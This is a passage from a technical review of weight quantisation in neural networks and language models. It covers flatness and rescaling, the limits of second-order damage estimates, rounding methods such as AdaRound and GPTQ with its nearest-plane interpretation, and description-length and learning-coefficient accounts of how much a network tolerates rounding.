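The coefficients also helped in choosing bit widths for individual matrices. At an average of 3.25 bits, this lowered perplexity from 7.11 with a uniform width to 6.39, compared with 5.61 for the unrounded model. The coefficients for this result were estimated on random tokens, using KL divergence in place of perplexity. At about 4 bits, the gain was much smaller, from 6.02 to 5.91.

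The theorem does not cover methods such as GPTQ that use calibration data to choose how to round the weights. These methods minimise the error in the layer's output, ‖WX − ŴX‖², where X holds sample inputs and Ŵ the rounded weights. The resulting weight error may be larger if it lies in directions where the inputs have only small components. The relative weight error t_l counts all directions equally, so it can rise even when the damage to the model falls.

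### Does flatness depend on how the weights are scaled?

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a serious objection to measuring flatness by curvature. Neighbouring ReLU layers can be rescaled in a way that changes the curvature but leaves every output unchanged. If one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink to a tenth, a given absolute change in the first layer's weights has a tenth of its former effect, and the curvature for those weights falls to a hundredth.

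Suppose two layers each contribute 5,000 to a trace of 10⁴. If the first layer's weights grow tenfold and the second's shrink tenfold, the contributions become 50 and 500,000. The trace is then about fifty times as large, although the network computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest curvature of any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily large. They also show that every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat if flatness means the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, because the rescaled copies make that volume infinite.

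They directed this objection at claims that flat minima generalise better. It is weaker for rounding, because rescaling can change the actual damage. On a fixed grid with Δ = 0.01, the trace formula predicts damage of 0.042 nats before the rescaling and about 2.1 nats after. But if the step is proportional to the size of each layer's weights, the first layer's step grows to 0.1 and the second's shrinks to 0.001. The predicted damage is then (0.1² × 50 + 0.001² × 500,000)/24, which is again 0.042 nats. In each layer, the change in step size exactly offsets the change in curvature.

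So both the step and the curvature have to be measured relative to the size of the weights. The coefficient α_l in the linearity theorem does this through the factor ‖W_l‖². *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a general measure of flatness that uses the same correction.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling single neurons, rather than whole layers, can still change the corrected measures. With one scale per matrix, however, rescaling single neurons also changes the rounding damage, as it did in MobileNetV2, so the change in the measures may reflect a real change in that damage.

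*QDrop* (Wei, Gong and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that avoids even this problem. It takes the average rise in loss when each weight is multiplied by 1 + v, where v is random noise. When the v's are independent with mean zero, the curvature term is proportional to Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ², and rescaling leaves each product Hᵢᵢwᵢ² unchanged. This noise resembles the rounding error on a floating-point grid, which grows with the size of the weight. It models an evenly spaced grid less well, because small weights on that grid get errors as large as those of big ones.

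Correcting for weight size can change which of two networks looks flatter. *QGen* (AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues, 2024) compared image classifiers trained at full precision with others trained with simulated rounding. One of its tests adds random noise to the weights and gives flatter networks a lower score. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 7.9 at full precision and 35.0 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit network looked much sharper. But its weights were also smaller, with a total length of 213 compared with 379. After adjusting the score for weight size, the order reversed, with 22.2 at full precision and 17.8 at 4 bits.

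Most of the other networks were also flatter than their full-precision versions on the corrected scores. A 4-bit ResNet-50 trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset was a clear exception, scoring 6.4 compared with 5.3 for its full-precision version. These networks were rounded during training, so they are evidence only about how to measure flatness.

### When the steps are too large

Hu and colleagues argue that the second-order approximation already fails at 4 bits. For the whole of Llama 3.2 1B, they estimated a gradient term of 0.0009 and a curvature term of −0.00006, but the loss rose by 0.100. They attribute the gap to the distance between the original and rounded weights, which they consider too large for an approximation based on derivatives at the original weights.

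Their own measurements suggest otherwise. They also recorded the loss after moving the weights only part of the way towards their rounded values. If the quadratic approximation holds, the rise in loss minus the gradient term should be proportional to the square of the fraction moved. The last column of the table, calculated from their measurements, tests this.

| Fraction of the way | Loss rise | Gradient term | (Rise − gradient term) ÷ fraction² |
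|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000181 | 0.0000089 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.000273 | 0.000045 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.00009 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0009 | 0.099 |

The last column is nearly constant. A quadratic curve fitted to the smallest steps would predict a rise of about 0.093 at full rounding, 7% below the actual value. So the quadratic approximation works well here, and the error comes from the estimate of the Hessian, which was about 1,500 times too small and had the wrong sign.

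Hu and colleagues estimated the Hessian from products of gradients, with a minus sign that always makes the curvature term negative. The size of the error may come from averaging the gradient over a passage's tokens before squaring it, which would shrink the estimate by a factor of roughly the number of tokens.

The post-quantisation integral is a more accurate alternative that adds up the gradient at many points on the straight line from the original to the rounded weights. With 32 points, it predicted a loss increase of 0.1026 in a test where the actual increase was 0.1024. Because it needs the rounded weights, it can identify harmful errors only after a first rounding.

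In the same experiment, the rises from rounding each layer alone sum to 0.093, not far from the 0.100 for rounding all layers together. Hu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the damage from separate layers does not add up as the linearity theorem requires. *FAMPWQ* (2026) tested two pairs of layers in LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, one adjacent and one far apart, and found that the separate rises in perplexity matched the joint rise to within 0.1%. Interactions too small to notice in one pair could still accumulate over the many pairs in a whole model.

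The quadratic approximation breaks down at lower bit widths. The linearity theorem's predictions diverge below about 3 bits, and at 2 bits the damage to Qwen3-8B grew much more than the error variance did. One possible cause, according to *VisionMX*, is that large errors can push a network across the kinks in its activation functions, such as the point where a ReLU switches off. The derivatives at the trained weights contain no information about the loss beyond those kinks.

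Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss further out. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, model it as a nearly flat basin surrounded by steep walls. In their simplest example, the loss in one direction y is

(μ/2) · max(|y| − r, 0)²,

which is zero up to a distance r from the centre and then climbs. Take r = 0.05 and μ = 1,000, with the trained network at the centre. The curvature there is zero, so the Hessian predicts no damage from any error in y. An error of 0.04 indeed does no harm, but an error of 0.1 raises the loss by 1.25. When the grid step is about as wide as the basin, the Hessian can therefore badly underestimate the damage.

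Slices through the loss around trained networks of three architectures had a roughly flat floor and steeper sides. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these slices cover only the directions they sampled. The figures for Llama 3.2 1B show no flat floor along the path of 4-bit rounding, since even for the smallest steps the loss rises with the square of the distance. Any steep sides there must lie further out or affect too few directions to show in the total.

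*SignRoundV2* (2025) handles large rounding errors by measuring the gradient at the rounded weights instead of the original ones. It multiplies this gradient by the rounding error δ to estimate how much damage each layer causes, and gives the most sensitive layers more bits. If the loss were exactly quadratic with its minimum at the trained weights, the gradient at the rounded weights would be Hδ and the estimate would be δᵀHδ, twice the true damage. A factor of two shared by all layers doesn't affect their ranking. Unlike the Hessian at the trained weights, the gradient at the rounded weights reflects a steep rise in the loss that the rounding has already reached.

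## How much does it help to choose the direction of rounding with care?

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are always equal, and both of its weights are 0.4 on a grid of whole numbers. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0, so when each input is 1, the output is 0 instead of 0.8. Rounding one weight up and the other down gives an output of 1, which reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.2. Yet this moves the weights further from the originals, with an error vector of length 0.72 instead of 0.57. Round-to-nearest minimises the error of each weight, but the next layer receives only the sum, where errors of opposite sign cancel.

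The curvature term of the loss, ½δᵀHδ, contains the same effect. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, give an example with two weights whose Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The damage is then proportional to

δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₁δ₂.

The squared terms depend only on the sizes of the errors, but the last term is negative when the errors have opposite signs. Errors of −0.4 and −0.4 give 0.48, while −0.4 and +0.6 give 0.28.

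### Searching for a good pattern

Each weight has one grid value below it and one above, so n weights allow 2ⁿ patterns of rounding up and down. Nagel and colleagues rounded the first layer of ResNet18 to 4 bits using 100 random patterns, and left the rest of the network at full precision. They rounded each weight up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Accuracy averaged 52.06%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and the best pattern reached 63.06%. Round-to-nearest scored 52.29%, and 48 of the 100 random patterns beat it. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, reduced accuracy to 0.10%, the level of random guessing.

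Round-to-nearest did no better than the average random pattern, which is surprising because random rounding doubles the expected squared error of a weight, from Δ²/12 to Δ²/6, and so should do more damage on average. Presumably the nearest pattern happened to be a bad one for this layer. We can't tell from one layer of one network how often that happens, but the result shows how much accuracy can vary between patterns on the same grid.

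Nagel and colleagues' method, AdaRound, searches for a good pattern of rounding up and down. Minimising δᵀHδ when each δᵢ can take only two values is a quadratic problem in binary variables. It is NP-hard, and even the Hessian of one layer is usually too large to compute. They therefore assume that layers don't interact, that the outputs of a layer affect the loss separately, and that the curvature for each output is the same for every input. The problem then splits into one small problem per neuron, which is to minimise (Σ δᵢxᵢ)², the squared error of the neuron's output, averaged over sample inputs.

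The small problems are still NP-hard, so AdaRound relaxes them:

1. Replace the choice of down or up by a number h between 0 and 1, which sets the weight to Δ(k + h), where kΔ is the grid value below the original weight.
2. Adjust all the h's by gradient descent to reduce the output error.
3. Add a penalty of 1 − |2h − 1|^β for each weight, which is zero only when h is 0 or 1. A large β makes the penalty nearly flat in the middle, so the h's can move freely at first. Lowering β then pushes them to one end or the other.

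For ResNet18 this took 1,024 unlabelled images and ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The results at 4 bits, with one scale per layer and unrounded activations, were:

| Network | Unrounded | Round-to-nearest | AdaRound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 69.68% | 23.99% | 68.71% |
| ResNet50 | 76.07% | 35.60% | 75.23% |
| InceptionV3 | 77.40% | 1.67% | 75.76% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.72% | 8.09% | 69.78% |

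MobileNetV2 also had its channels rescaled before AdaRound, so not all of its gain comes from the rounding. Correcting the steady shift in each neuron's output, without changing any weights, raised ResNet18's accuracy only to 38.87%, so most of the damage came from errors that vary with the input.

AdaRound also made the choice of scale less critical. When the scale was fitted to the largest weight, ResNet18's accuracy was 0.23% with round-to-nearest and 61.96% with AdaRound on the same grid.

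### GPTQ, one weight at a time

AdaRound trains one extra number for every weight, which is expensive for a language model with billions of them. GPTQ, also known as OPTQ, needs no gradient descent. For a neuron with weights w, it looks for grid values v that make

‖Xw − Xv‖²

small, where each row of X is one sample input. If e = v − w, this equals eᵀ(XᵀX)e, so XᵀX plays the part of the Hessian.

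1. Compute XᵀX, add a small number λ to its diagonal, and invert the result to get a matrix G. A common choice for λ is 1% of the average diagonal entry.
2. Round the first weight to the nearest grid value, and call the error ε = v₁ − w₁.
3. Add εGⱼ₁/G₁₁ to each remaining weight j. Of all possible changes to the remaining weights, this one offsets the error best.
4. Drop the first input, and repeat from step 2 with the next weight at its updated value, using the inverse for the inputs that are left.

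GPTQ gets the inverses for every rounding step from a single matrix factorisation. All neurons in the layer can share that factorisation because GPTQ rounds their weights in the same order. An older method, OBQ, chose a separate order for each neuron, which made it much slower.

The same two weights of 0.4 can have inputs that are only partly aligned, for example with ones on the diagonal of XᵀX and 0.8 off it. If λ is negligible, G₂₁/G₁₁ is then −0.8. The first weight rounds to 0, so ε is −0.4, and the second weight rises from 0.4 to 0.72, which rounds to 1. The squared output error is 0.136, compared with 0.576 for round-to-nearest.

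If the inputs were always equal, the second weight would rise to 0.8, fully compensating for the error from rounding the first. If XᵀX had zeros off the diagonal, the second weight wouldn't change, and GPTQ would give the same result as round-to-nearest. GPTQ's whole benefit over round-to-nearest therefore depends on correlations between the inputs.

### The nearest plane

GPTQ makes its rounding choices one at a time and never revisits them, and for years it was unclear why this works so well. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) and *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (Birnick, 2025) independently found that GPTQ is equivalent to an older algorithm.

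If we measure the weights in grid steps and ignore clipping, v can be any list of whole numbers. The points Xv then form a lattice, a regular arrangement built from whole-number combinations of the columns of X. The best rounding gives the lattice point closest to the exact output Xw. Mathematicians and cryptographers have studied the problem of finding this point for decades, and it is NP-hard in general.

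László Babai published an approximate method in 1986. All lattice points with the same first coordinate v₁ lie on one plane (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), and the planes for different values of v₁ are parallel and evenly spaced. Babai's algorithm picks the plane nearest to the target, moves the target straight onto it, and repeats the procedure within that plane. GPTQ does the same thing, since rounding a weight selects the plane and adjusting the remaining weights moves the target onto it. The only difference is that GPTQ usually processes the coordinates in the opposite order.

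The picture also shows the reason for the advantage over round-to-nearest. Round-to-nearest sends every target in a slanted box to the lattice point at the box's centre, and the edges of the box are the columns of X. If two inputs are strongly correlated, their columns are nearly parallel, so the box is long and thin and its corners are far from the lattice point. Babai's boxes have right angles, so their corners are closer.

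Let dⱼ be the length of the part of column j that is perpendicular to all the columns still to come. This is the spacing of the planes in round j. The target is never more than half a spacing from the nearest plane, and the moves in different rounds are perpendicular, so

‖Xw − Xv‖² ≤ (Δ²/4) Σ dⱼ².

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues show that if the target is equally likely to be anywhere in its box, GPTQ's average squared error is a third of this limit, or (Δ²/12) Σ dⱼ². For round-to-nearest with random errors, the average is (Δ²/12) Σ ‖Xⱼ‖², where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the full length of column j. Since dⱼ is the length of a part of column j and never exceeds ‖Xⱼ‖, GPTQ's average error is no larger than round-to-nearest's.

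In the example with two weights, d₁² is 0.36 and d₂² is 1. The worst squared error is therefore 0.34 with GPTQ and 0.90 with round-to-nearest, and the averages are 0.113 and 0.167, respectively. GPTQ lowers the average squared error by only about a third for random weights, so setting both weights to 0.4 made its advantage look larger than it is on average.

The order of rounding matters too. The product of all the dⱼ² is the determinant of XᵀX, which is the same in every order, so the sum of the dⱼ² is smallest when they are as equal as possible. Finding the best order is NP-hard. Many implementations first round the weights whose inputs have the largest activations, because the errors can then spread over many remaining weights. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues tried a more careful ordering, which consistently lowered the sum but improved accuracy only modestly.

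A second bound compares GPTQ's error with that of the best possible rounding. In the two-weight example, GPTQ's error is at most 1.94 times the smallest possible, but with thousands of inputs the factor can be enormous. Mathematicians usually reduce it by first describing the same lattice with shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors, and Birnick suggests doing so for neural networks. But the lattices here have thousands of dimensions, and it isn't clear how to keep the codes within range after changing the vectors.

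Ordinary GPTQ's adjustments can push a weight past the end of the grid, where it clips, and then neither bound holds. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues built two variants that never clip. One separately stores the few weights that overflow, and the other allows codes of any size but gives common ones shorter bit strings. Both beat the original GPTQ in their tests. They argue that the theory should also apply to NVFP4, because each block's scale already fits its largest weight. That seems only partly right. NVFP4 values are unevenly spaced, so they don't form a lattice, and the adjustments can still push a weight past its block's maximum.

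### What the guarantees need

Zhang, Zhou and Saab (2022), in *Post-Training Quantization for Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, analysed GPFQ, a simpler relative of GPTQ. It keeps a running total u of the output error so far, and chooses each grid value to cancel as much of u as it can:

vₜ = round(wₜ + Xₜᵀu / ‖Xₜ‖²).

For m samples and N inputs, they prove that the squared error relative to the squared output is, with high probability, at most a constant times

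m Δ² log N / N.

Going from 1,024 inputs to 4,096 lowers this limit by a factor of 3.3. Under round-to-nearest, a wider layer has about the same relative error as a narrow one unless its weights align with the input. GPFQ does better because u has only m entries, one for each sample, and GPFQ can use the rounding of each of the N weights to bring u back towards zero. The error therefore hardly grows with N, while the squared output grows in proportion to N.

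The theorem applies only to a single layer whose original weights all lie within the range of the grid, and it assumes that the columns of X are independent random draws from certain distributions. It is useful only when m is much smaller than N. For language models, m is usually much larger than N, with perhaps a million calibration tokens for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

If the inputs were independent and of equal size, the expected error on new inputs would depend only on the length of the weight error, which round-to-nearest already minimises. The cancellation would then work only on the calibration samples. But Zhang, Zhou and Saab also show that if the data lie in a subspace of l dimensions, l can take the place of m, and new inputs from the same subspace benefit too. This version is more relevant to real networks, whose activations often lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions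 than they have entries.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, need no assumption about the data at all. For GPTQ with a small λ and no clipping, they prove that

‖Xw − Xv‖ ≤ (Δ/2) · √(Σ ‖Xⱼ‖²).

The matching limit for round-to-nearest is (Δ/2)√N times the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. If all N columns of X are identical and have length √m, the limits are (Δ/2)√(mN) for GPTQ and (Δ/2)N√m for round-to-nearest. With N = 4,096 inputs, GPTQ's limit is 1/64 of the limit for round-to-nearest.

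That ratio compares worst cases, so it is a poor guide to GPTQ's actual advantage. With random error signs, the typical error of round-to-nearest on these identical columns is about 0.29Δ√(mN), already below GPTQ's guaranteed limit of 0.5Δ√(mN). GPTQ's actual error is also far below that limit. Because the columns are identical, each weight's error can be passed on in full to the next weight, so only the last rounding error remains, and it contributes at most 0.5Δ√m.

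The analysis is more informative about λ. A very large λ turns GPTQ into round-to-nearest, and a very small one lets the weights move far from their original values. At the usual 1%, the proof guarantees only that the weights move by at most about five grid steps in root mean square, which is a third of the width of a 4-bit grid. Zhang and colleagues expect much smaller movements in practice, but they construct cases in which a single weight moves by a number of steps proportional to √N. If GPTQ rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, the dependence on N falls to √(log N) with high probability.

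Limiting the drift also helps on new data. The expected squared error on a fresh input is the average over the calibration samples plus

(w − v)ᵀ(C − XᵀX/m)(w − v),

where C is the true average of the products of pairs of inputs. The second term is small if the calibration data are representative, or if v stays close to w.

None of these results bounds the perplexity or accuracy of a whole language model.

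### Aiming past the single layer

GPTQ rounds the earlier layers first, so a late layer receives slightly wrong inputs X̃ instead of X. The usual implementation then compares the rounded weights' output, X̃v, with the original weights' output on the same inputs, X̃w. It does not correct the difference Xw − X̃w caused by rounding the earlier layers.

A more ambitious target is Xw, the output of the original network. Qronos rounds the first weight to suit this target and refits all the others, then continues as GPTQ does. Zhang and colleagues show that the only part of the inherited difference that then remains is the part the new inputs can't reproduce. The change is simpler in Birnick's picture, where the lattice now comes from X̃ and the target stays at Xw.

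In AdaRound, this target had already raised ResNet18's accuracy from 66.56% to 68.37%, and taking the activation function into account added another 0.2 points.

For language models, the benefit depends on how large the inherited errors are. GPTAQ, a version of GPTQ, also targets Xw. *ReQuant* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on ten benchmarks, using rotated weights. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, GPTAQ raised Llama-3-8B's average score from GPTQ's 65.22% to 65.50% and left Qwen3-14B's unchanged. When activations were also 4-bit, GPTAQ raised Llama-3-70B's average from 58.09% to 66.20% but lowered Qwen3-14B's by almost a percentage point.

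One can also choose the rounding to match the model's final predictions rather than each layer's outputs. *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* describes a way to do this for all layers at once. The method starts from up-or-down preferences computed with GPTQ's error spreading and groups them into short vectors that share a small codebook. Only the codebook needs training, which cuts the number of trainable values to about 0.2% of AdaRound's. Training uses 128 samples and minimises the KL divergence between the rounded and original models' probabilities. On OPT-350M, this gave lower perplexity than AdaRound after the same number of steps, though AdaRound might catch up with more steps.

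Minimising the estimated rise in the network's loss is a better target in principle than minimising a layer's own output error, but it can give lower accuracy. When Nagel and colleagues rounded only the first layer of ResNet18, minimising the estimated rise in loss gave 68.62% accuracy, while minimising the layer's output error gave 69.39%. The loss estimate relied on a second-order approximation, and its errors may have outweighed the benefit of the better target.

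### Gains at 4, 3 and 2 bits

ReQuant takes a network that another method has already rounded and revisits its weights one by one. It tries moving each weight by one or two grid steps and keeps the best move if that lowers the layer's output error. The scales and the grid never change, so any improvement comes purely from choosing different grid values. With 4-bit weights, one scale per output channel and 16-bit activations, Ma and colleagues report these averages over the ten benchmarks:

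| Rounding | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.19% | 71.24% |
| Round-to-nearest | 61.78% | 68.03% |
| Round-to-nearest, then ReQuant | 64.04% | 70.54% |
| GPTQ | 65.22% | 70.52% |
| GPTQ, then ReQuant | 65.55% | 70.69% |

In both models, GPTQ recovered 78% of the accuracy that round-to-nearest lost. It also brought the predicted probabilities closer to the original model's by a similar proportion. In Llama-3-8B, the KL divergence from the original model on WikiText-2 was 0.180 with round-to-nearest and 0.054 with GPTQ. The calibration samples also came from WikiText-2, which could have favoured GPTQ, but on chat transcripts the divergence still fell from 0.115 to 0.038.

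Gains from better rounding grow as the grid gets coarser. Ma and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with activations at 4 bits throughout, so part of the loss in the next table has nothing to do with the weights:

| Weight bits | GPTQ | GPTQ, then ReQuant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.29% | 61.82% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 57.10% | 58.61% | 1.51 |
| 2 | 35.88% | 41.00% | 5.12 |

Guessing would score about 31% on these benchmarks, so even the improved 2-bit version kept less than a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. GPTQ also left the 2-bit Qwen3-8B useless. Careful rounding makes the largest difference at 2 bits, but the resulting models are still poor.

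At 3 bits, finer scales can matter more than the direction of rounding, at least when the method sees no data. Hsieh and Kung (2026), in *ReRound*, leave most weights at the nearest value and reconsider those close to the midpoint between two grid values, where the wrong direction costs least. A generative model trained on the network's own weights suggests which way they should go. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the averages over four benchmarks were:

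| Rounding | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, one scale per channel | 64.4% | 50.6% |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 128 | 66.4% | 61.9% |
| ReRound, groups of 128 | 67.4% | 62.0% |

The unrounded model scored 68.1%. At 3 bits, using smaller groups raised the score by 11.3 points, and ReRound added 0.1, which is well within chance. A method that doesn't use the inputs has no information about which of them are correlated, so it has little basis for making rounding errors cancel.

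### The network's share and the method's

Round-to-nearest ignores how rounding affects the network's outputs, so the accuracy that remains is a fair measure of the network's own tolerance. Llama-3-8B kept about 88% of its above-chance accuracy with 4-bit round-to-nearest and 97% with GPTQ, while Qwen3-14B kept 92% and 98%. With the smaller groups of NVFP4, round-to-nearest lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by less than half a point, which leaves almost nothing for a better method to recover. For large language models at 4 bits, then, most of the tolerance comes from the network itself rather than from careful rounding.

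A collapse in accuracy under round-to-nearest doesn't prove that the grid is too coarse for the network. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, round-to-nearest reduced Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 72.92% to 32.78%, close to guessing. ReQuant started from that rounded model, kept its grid, and raised accuracy to 66.93%. Similarly, AdaRound raised ResNet18 from 23.99% under round-to-nearest to 68.71%, while still rounding each weight to one of its two neighbouring grid values. In both cases the grid contained a good network that round-to-nearest missed, and in ResNet18's case that network was very near the original.

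## Does tolerance to rounding show how little information the weights hold?

If a version of a network with its weights on a coarse grid performs well, that version can be described with a few bits per weight plus the scales. Tolerance to rounding therefore sets an upper limit on the information a network needs to perform that well. People often reason in the opposite direction and explain the tolerance by saying that training puts little information into each weight.

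A network whose weights hold little information does not necessarily tolerate rounding. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that a network holds very little information before training, since the architecture and a random seed are enough to recreate every weight. Yet rounding changed the final hidden state of the untrained Qwen3-32B 6.7 times as much as that of the trained model, with each change measured relative to the length of the hidden state.

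### A message in two parts

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Hinton and van Camp applied the principle to neural networks in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Subia-Waud and Dasmahapatra (2022), in *Weight Fixing Networks*, explain it with an example in which Alice has a set of inputs and Bob wants to send her the correct outputs. Bob sends a network, followed by corrections to its predictions. Alice runs the network on the inputs and applies the corrections.

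For a language model, the whole message has length

bits for the weights + Σ log₂(1/p(xᵢ)),

because an efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on a token to which the model gave probability p. The sum is the model's total loss on the data, converted into bits.

Rounding shortens the description of the network but lengthens the corrections. For a model with a billion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 saves 12 billion bits. If the loss rises by 0.02 nats per token, the corrections grow by about 0.029 bits per token, so rounding shortens the whole message only when the data contain fewer than about 400 billion tokens.

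The same trade-off determines the best grid step. Suppose the loss per token has curvature h in one weight. Over n tokens, a step of Δ adds nhΔ²/24 nats to the corrections on average, and storing the weight takes ln(1/Δ) nats plus a constant. The total is smallest at Δ = √(12/(nh)). Four times as much data halves this step and adds one bit per weight. A flatter loss allows a larger step.

The nominal bit width overstates how many bits are needed to store the weights, because a code can use fewer bits for more frequent values. In an example by Subia-Waud and Dasmahapatra, nine weights take four different values, one of them five times. At two bits per weight they would take 18 bits, but a code that uses 1 to 3 bits per weight needs only 15. The saving is larger when the weights follow a bell curve and are rounded to a grid from −7 to 7 that covers ±4 standard deviations. Values near zero are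 then so common that an average of about 2.9 bits per weight is enough, instead of 4.

### Directions that cost nothing

A weight needs no digits if it can take any value without changing the loss. More often, several weights can change together while the loss stays the same, as in the rescaling of neighbouring ReLU layers. Both are forms of degeneracy, which also includes directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically.

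Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of a network's complexity. The constant c and the whole number m, the multiplicity, have less influence when ε is very small. Four losses with two weights, each between −1 and 1, show what λ responds to:

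| Rise in loss | Region with a rise of at most ε | Area | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc | πε | 1 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | ellipse | πε/10 | 1 |
| w₁² | strip | 4√ε | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | cross | 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1/2 |

Making the bowl a hundred times steeper in one direction shrinks the area but leaves λ unchanged, whereas removing the slope in that direction halves λ. The cross has m = 2, which accounts for its extra logarithm. Statisticians call a model regular if it has positive curvature in every direction. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2 however large or small the curvature is, and degeneracy makes λ smaller.

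Urdshals and colleagues prove that if the n training examples are independent and some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly, there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log n. The code gives shorter descriptions to predictions that occupy a larger volume of weight space. For a regular model the excess is (d/2) log n, or half a log n per weight, which is the same growth as with the best grid step.

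### From volumes to bits per weight

The theorem describes an ideal code, and rounding uses a grid. To connect them, Urdshals and colleagues compare volumes. A grid cell with sides of length Δ has volume Δ^d, and they require this to be no larger than the region of acceptable weights:

Δ^d ≤ ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The number of grid values per weight is proportional to 1/Δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by d therefore gives

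bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

For a regular model this is ½ log₂(1/ε), so each extra bit quarters the damage, as the trace formula also predicts.

The weak step is the comparison of volumes. To guarantee that the loss rises by at most ε, the cell has to lie inside the acceptable region, and Urdshals and colleagues offer the volume condition only as a proxy for that. If the region is long and thin, a cell with less volume can still extend outside it.

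For ε = 0.0001, the strip in the table is 0.02 wide and 2 long, so its area is 0.04. A square cell with sides of 0.2 has the same area but is ten times as wide as the strip, so rounding w₁ causes average damage of 0.0033, or 33 times the tolerance. The formula gives 3.3 bits per weight. That average is correct if w₁ gets 6.6 bits and w₂ gets none, but a grid with the same step for both weights needs 6.6 bits for each.

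The shortcut works for a round bowl. If there are many weights and the cell and the bowl have equal volumes, the average damage is only about 1.4ε.

Volume is a better guide to whether a good grid point exists than to whether round-to-nearest will find it. A randomly placed grid with spacing Δ in d dimensions has on average V/Δ^d points inside a region of volume V. If the region of acceptable weights has the same volume as a grid cell, we can expect it to contain about one grid point, but that point may lie far along the valley from the trained weights.

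In *Soft Quantization*, Bernstein, Di Carlo and Schwab (2026) found such distant points by fine-tuning ResNet-20, a small image classifier, while an added force pulled weights with similar values into clusters. One resulting network used about 3.8 bits per weight and lay 50% further from the original weights than a standard 4-bit rounding did, yet its loss rose much less than it would have under random noise of the same size. The standard rounding raised the loss about as much as random noise of its own size. In this network, at least, good coarse weights lay along flat directions that rounding alone didn't favour.

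Damage curves also suggest that round-to-nearest gains little from free directions. The loss of Llama 3.2 1B rose with the square of the distance towards its rounded weights, which implies that each extra bit cuts the damage fourfold. If the formula applied to round-to-nearest and λ were d/4, each extra bit would cut the damage 16-fold, and more degeneracy would make the drop steeper. A rounding error nearly always has some component across the valley, where the loss is quadratic.

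### The Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ predicts tolerance in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. For each checkpoint, they tuned the clipping range, then looked for the smallest number of evenly spaced grid values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5, where the damage curves bend sharply.

To estimate λ, they let the weights wander at random near their trained values, with one force pulling them towards low loss and another pulling them back to the start. The estimate is

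λ̂ = nβ·(average loss while wandering − loss at the start),

where nβ is the strength of the pull towards low loss. Without the pull back to the start, each direction with ordinary curvature would add 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. It would therefore contribute ½ to λ̂, and d such directions would give d/2. A free direction contributes nothing.

Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ needed more grid values. Over a large part of training, straight-line fits accounted for about 98% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.98).

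However, under the formula, the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, should rise in proportion to λ, so the number of values should grow exponentially. Urdshals and colleagues fitted straight lines to the number of values. A gentle exponential looks almost straight over a short range, so their fits neither refute nor confirm the formula.

The magnitudes are a bigger problem. Estimated λ is in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. For λ = 500 and a billion weights, that is half a millionth of a bit, and changing λ by a few hundred should have no visible effect on the grid. Even a regular model would need only half a bit per weight. The volume law holds as ε goes to zero, so a tolerance of 0.5 is probably too large for it to apply. Other tolerances gave similar-looking curves.

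Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic for large networks, and they compare them only between checkpoints of the same model. Their settings may explain the low values. They used nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 300 towards the starting point. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h then contributes

½·h/(h + 10),

so directions much flatter than 10 hardly count. If nearly all directions are that flat, λ̂ is about tr(H)/20, and a trace of 10⁴ would give 500. The estimate would then mostly measure average curvature, which the trace formula already connects to rounding damage, and the correlation would tell us little about degeneracy. This calculation is only a guide, because the weights wandered for just 100 or 200 steps, probably too few to settle into the distribution it assumes.

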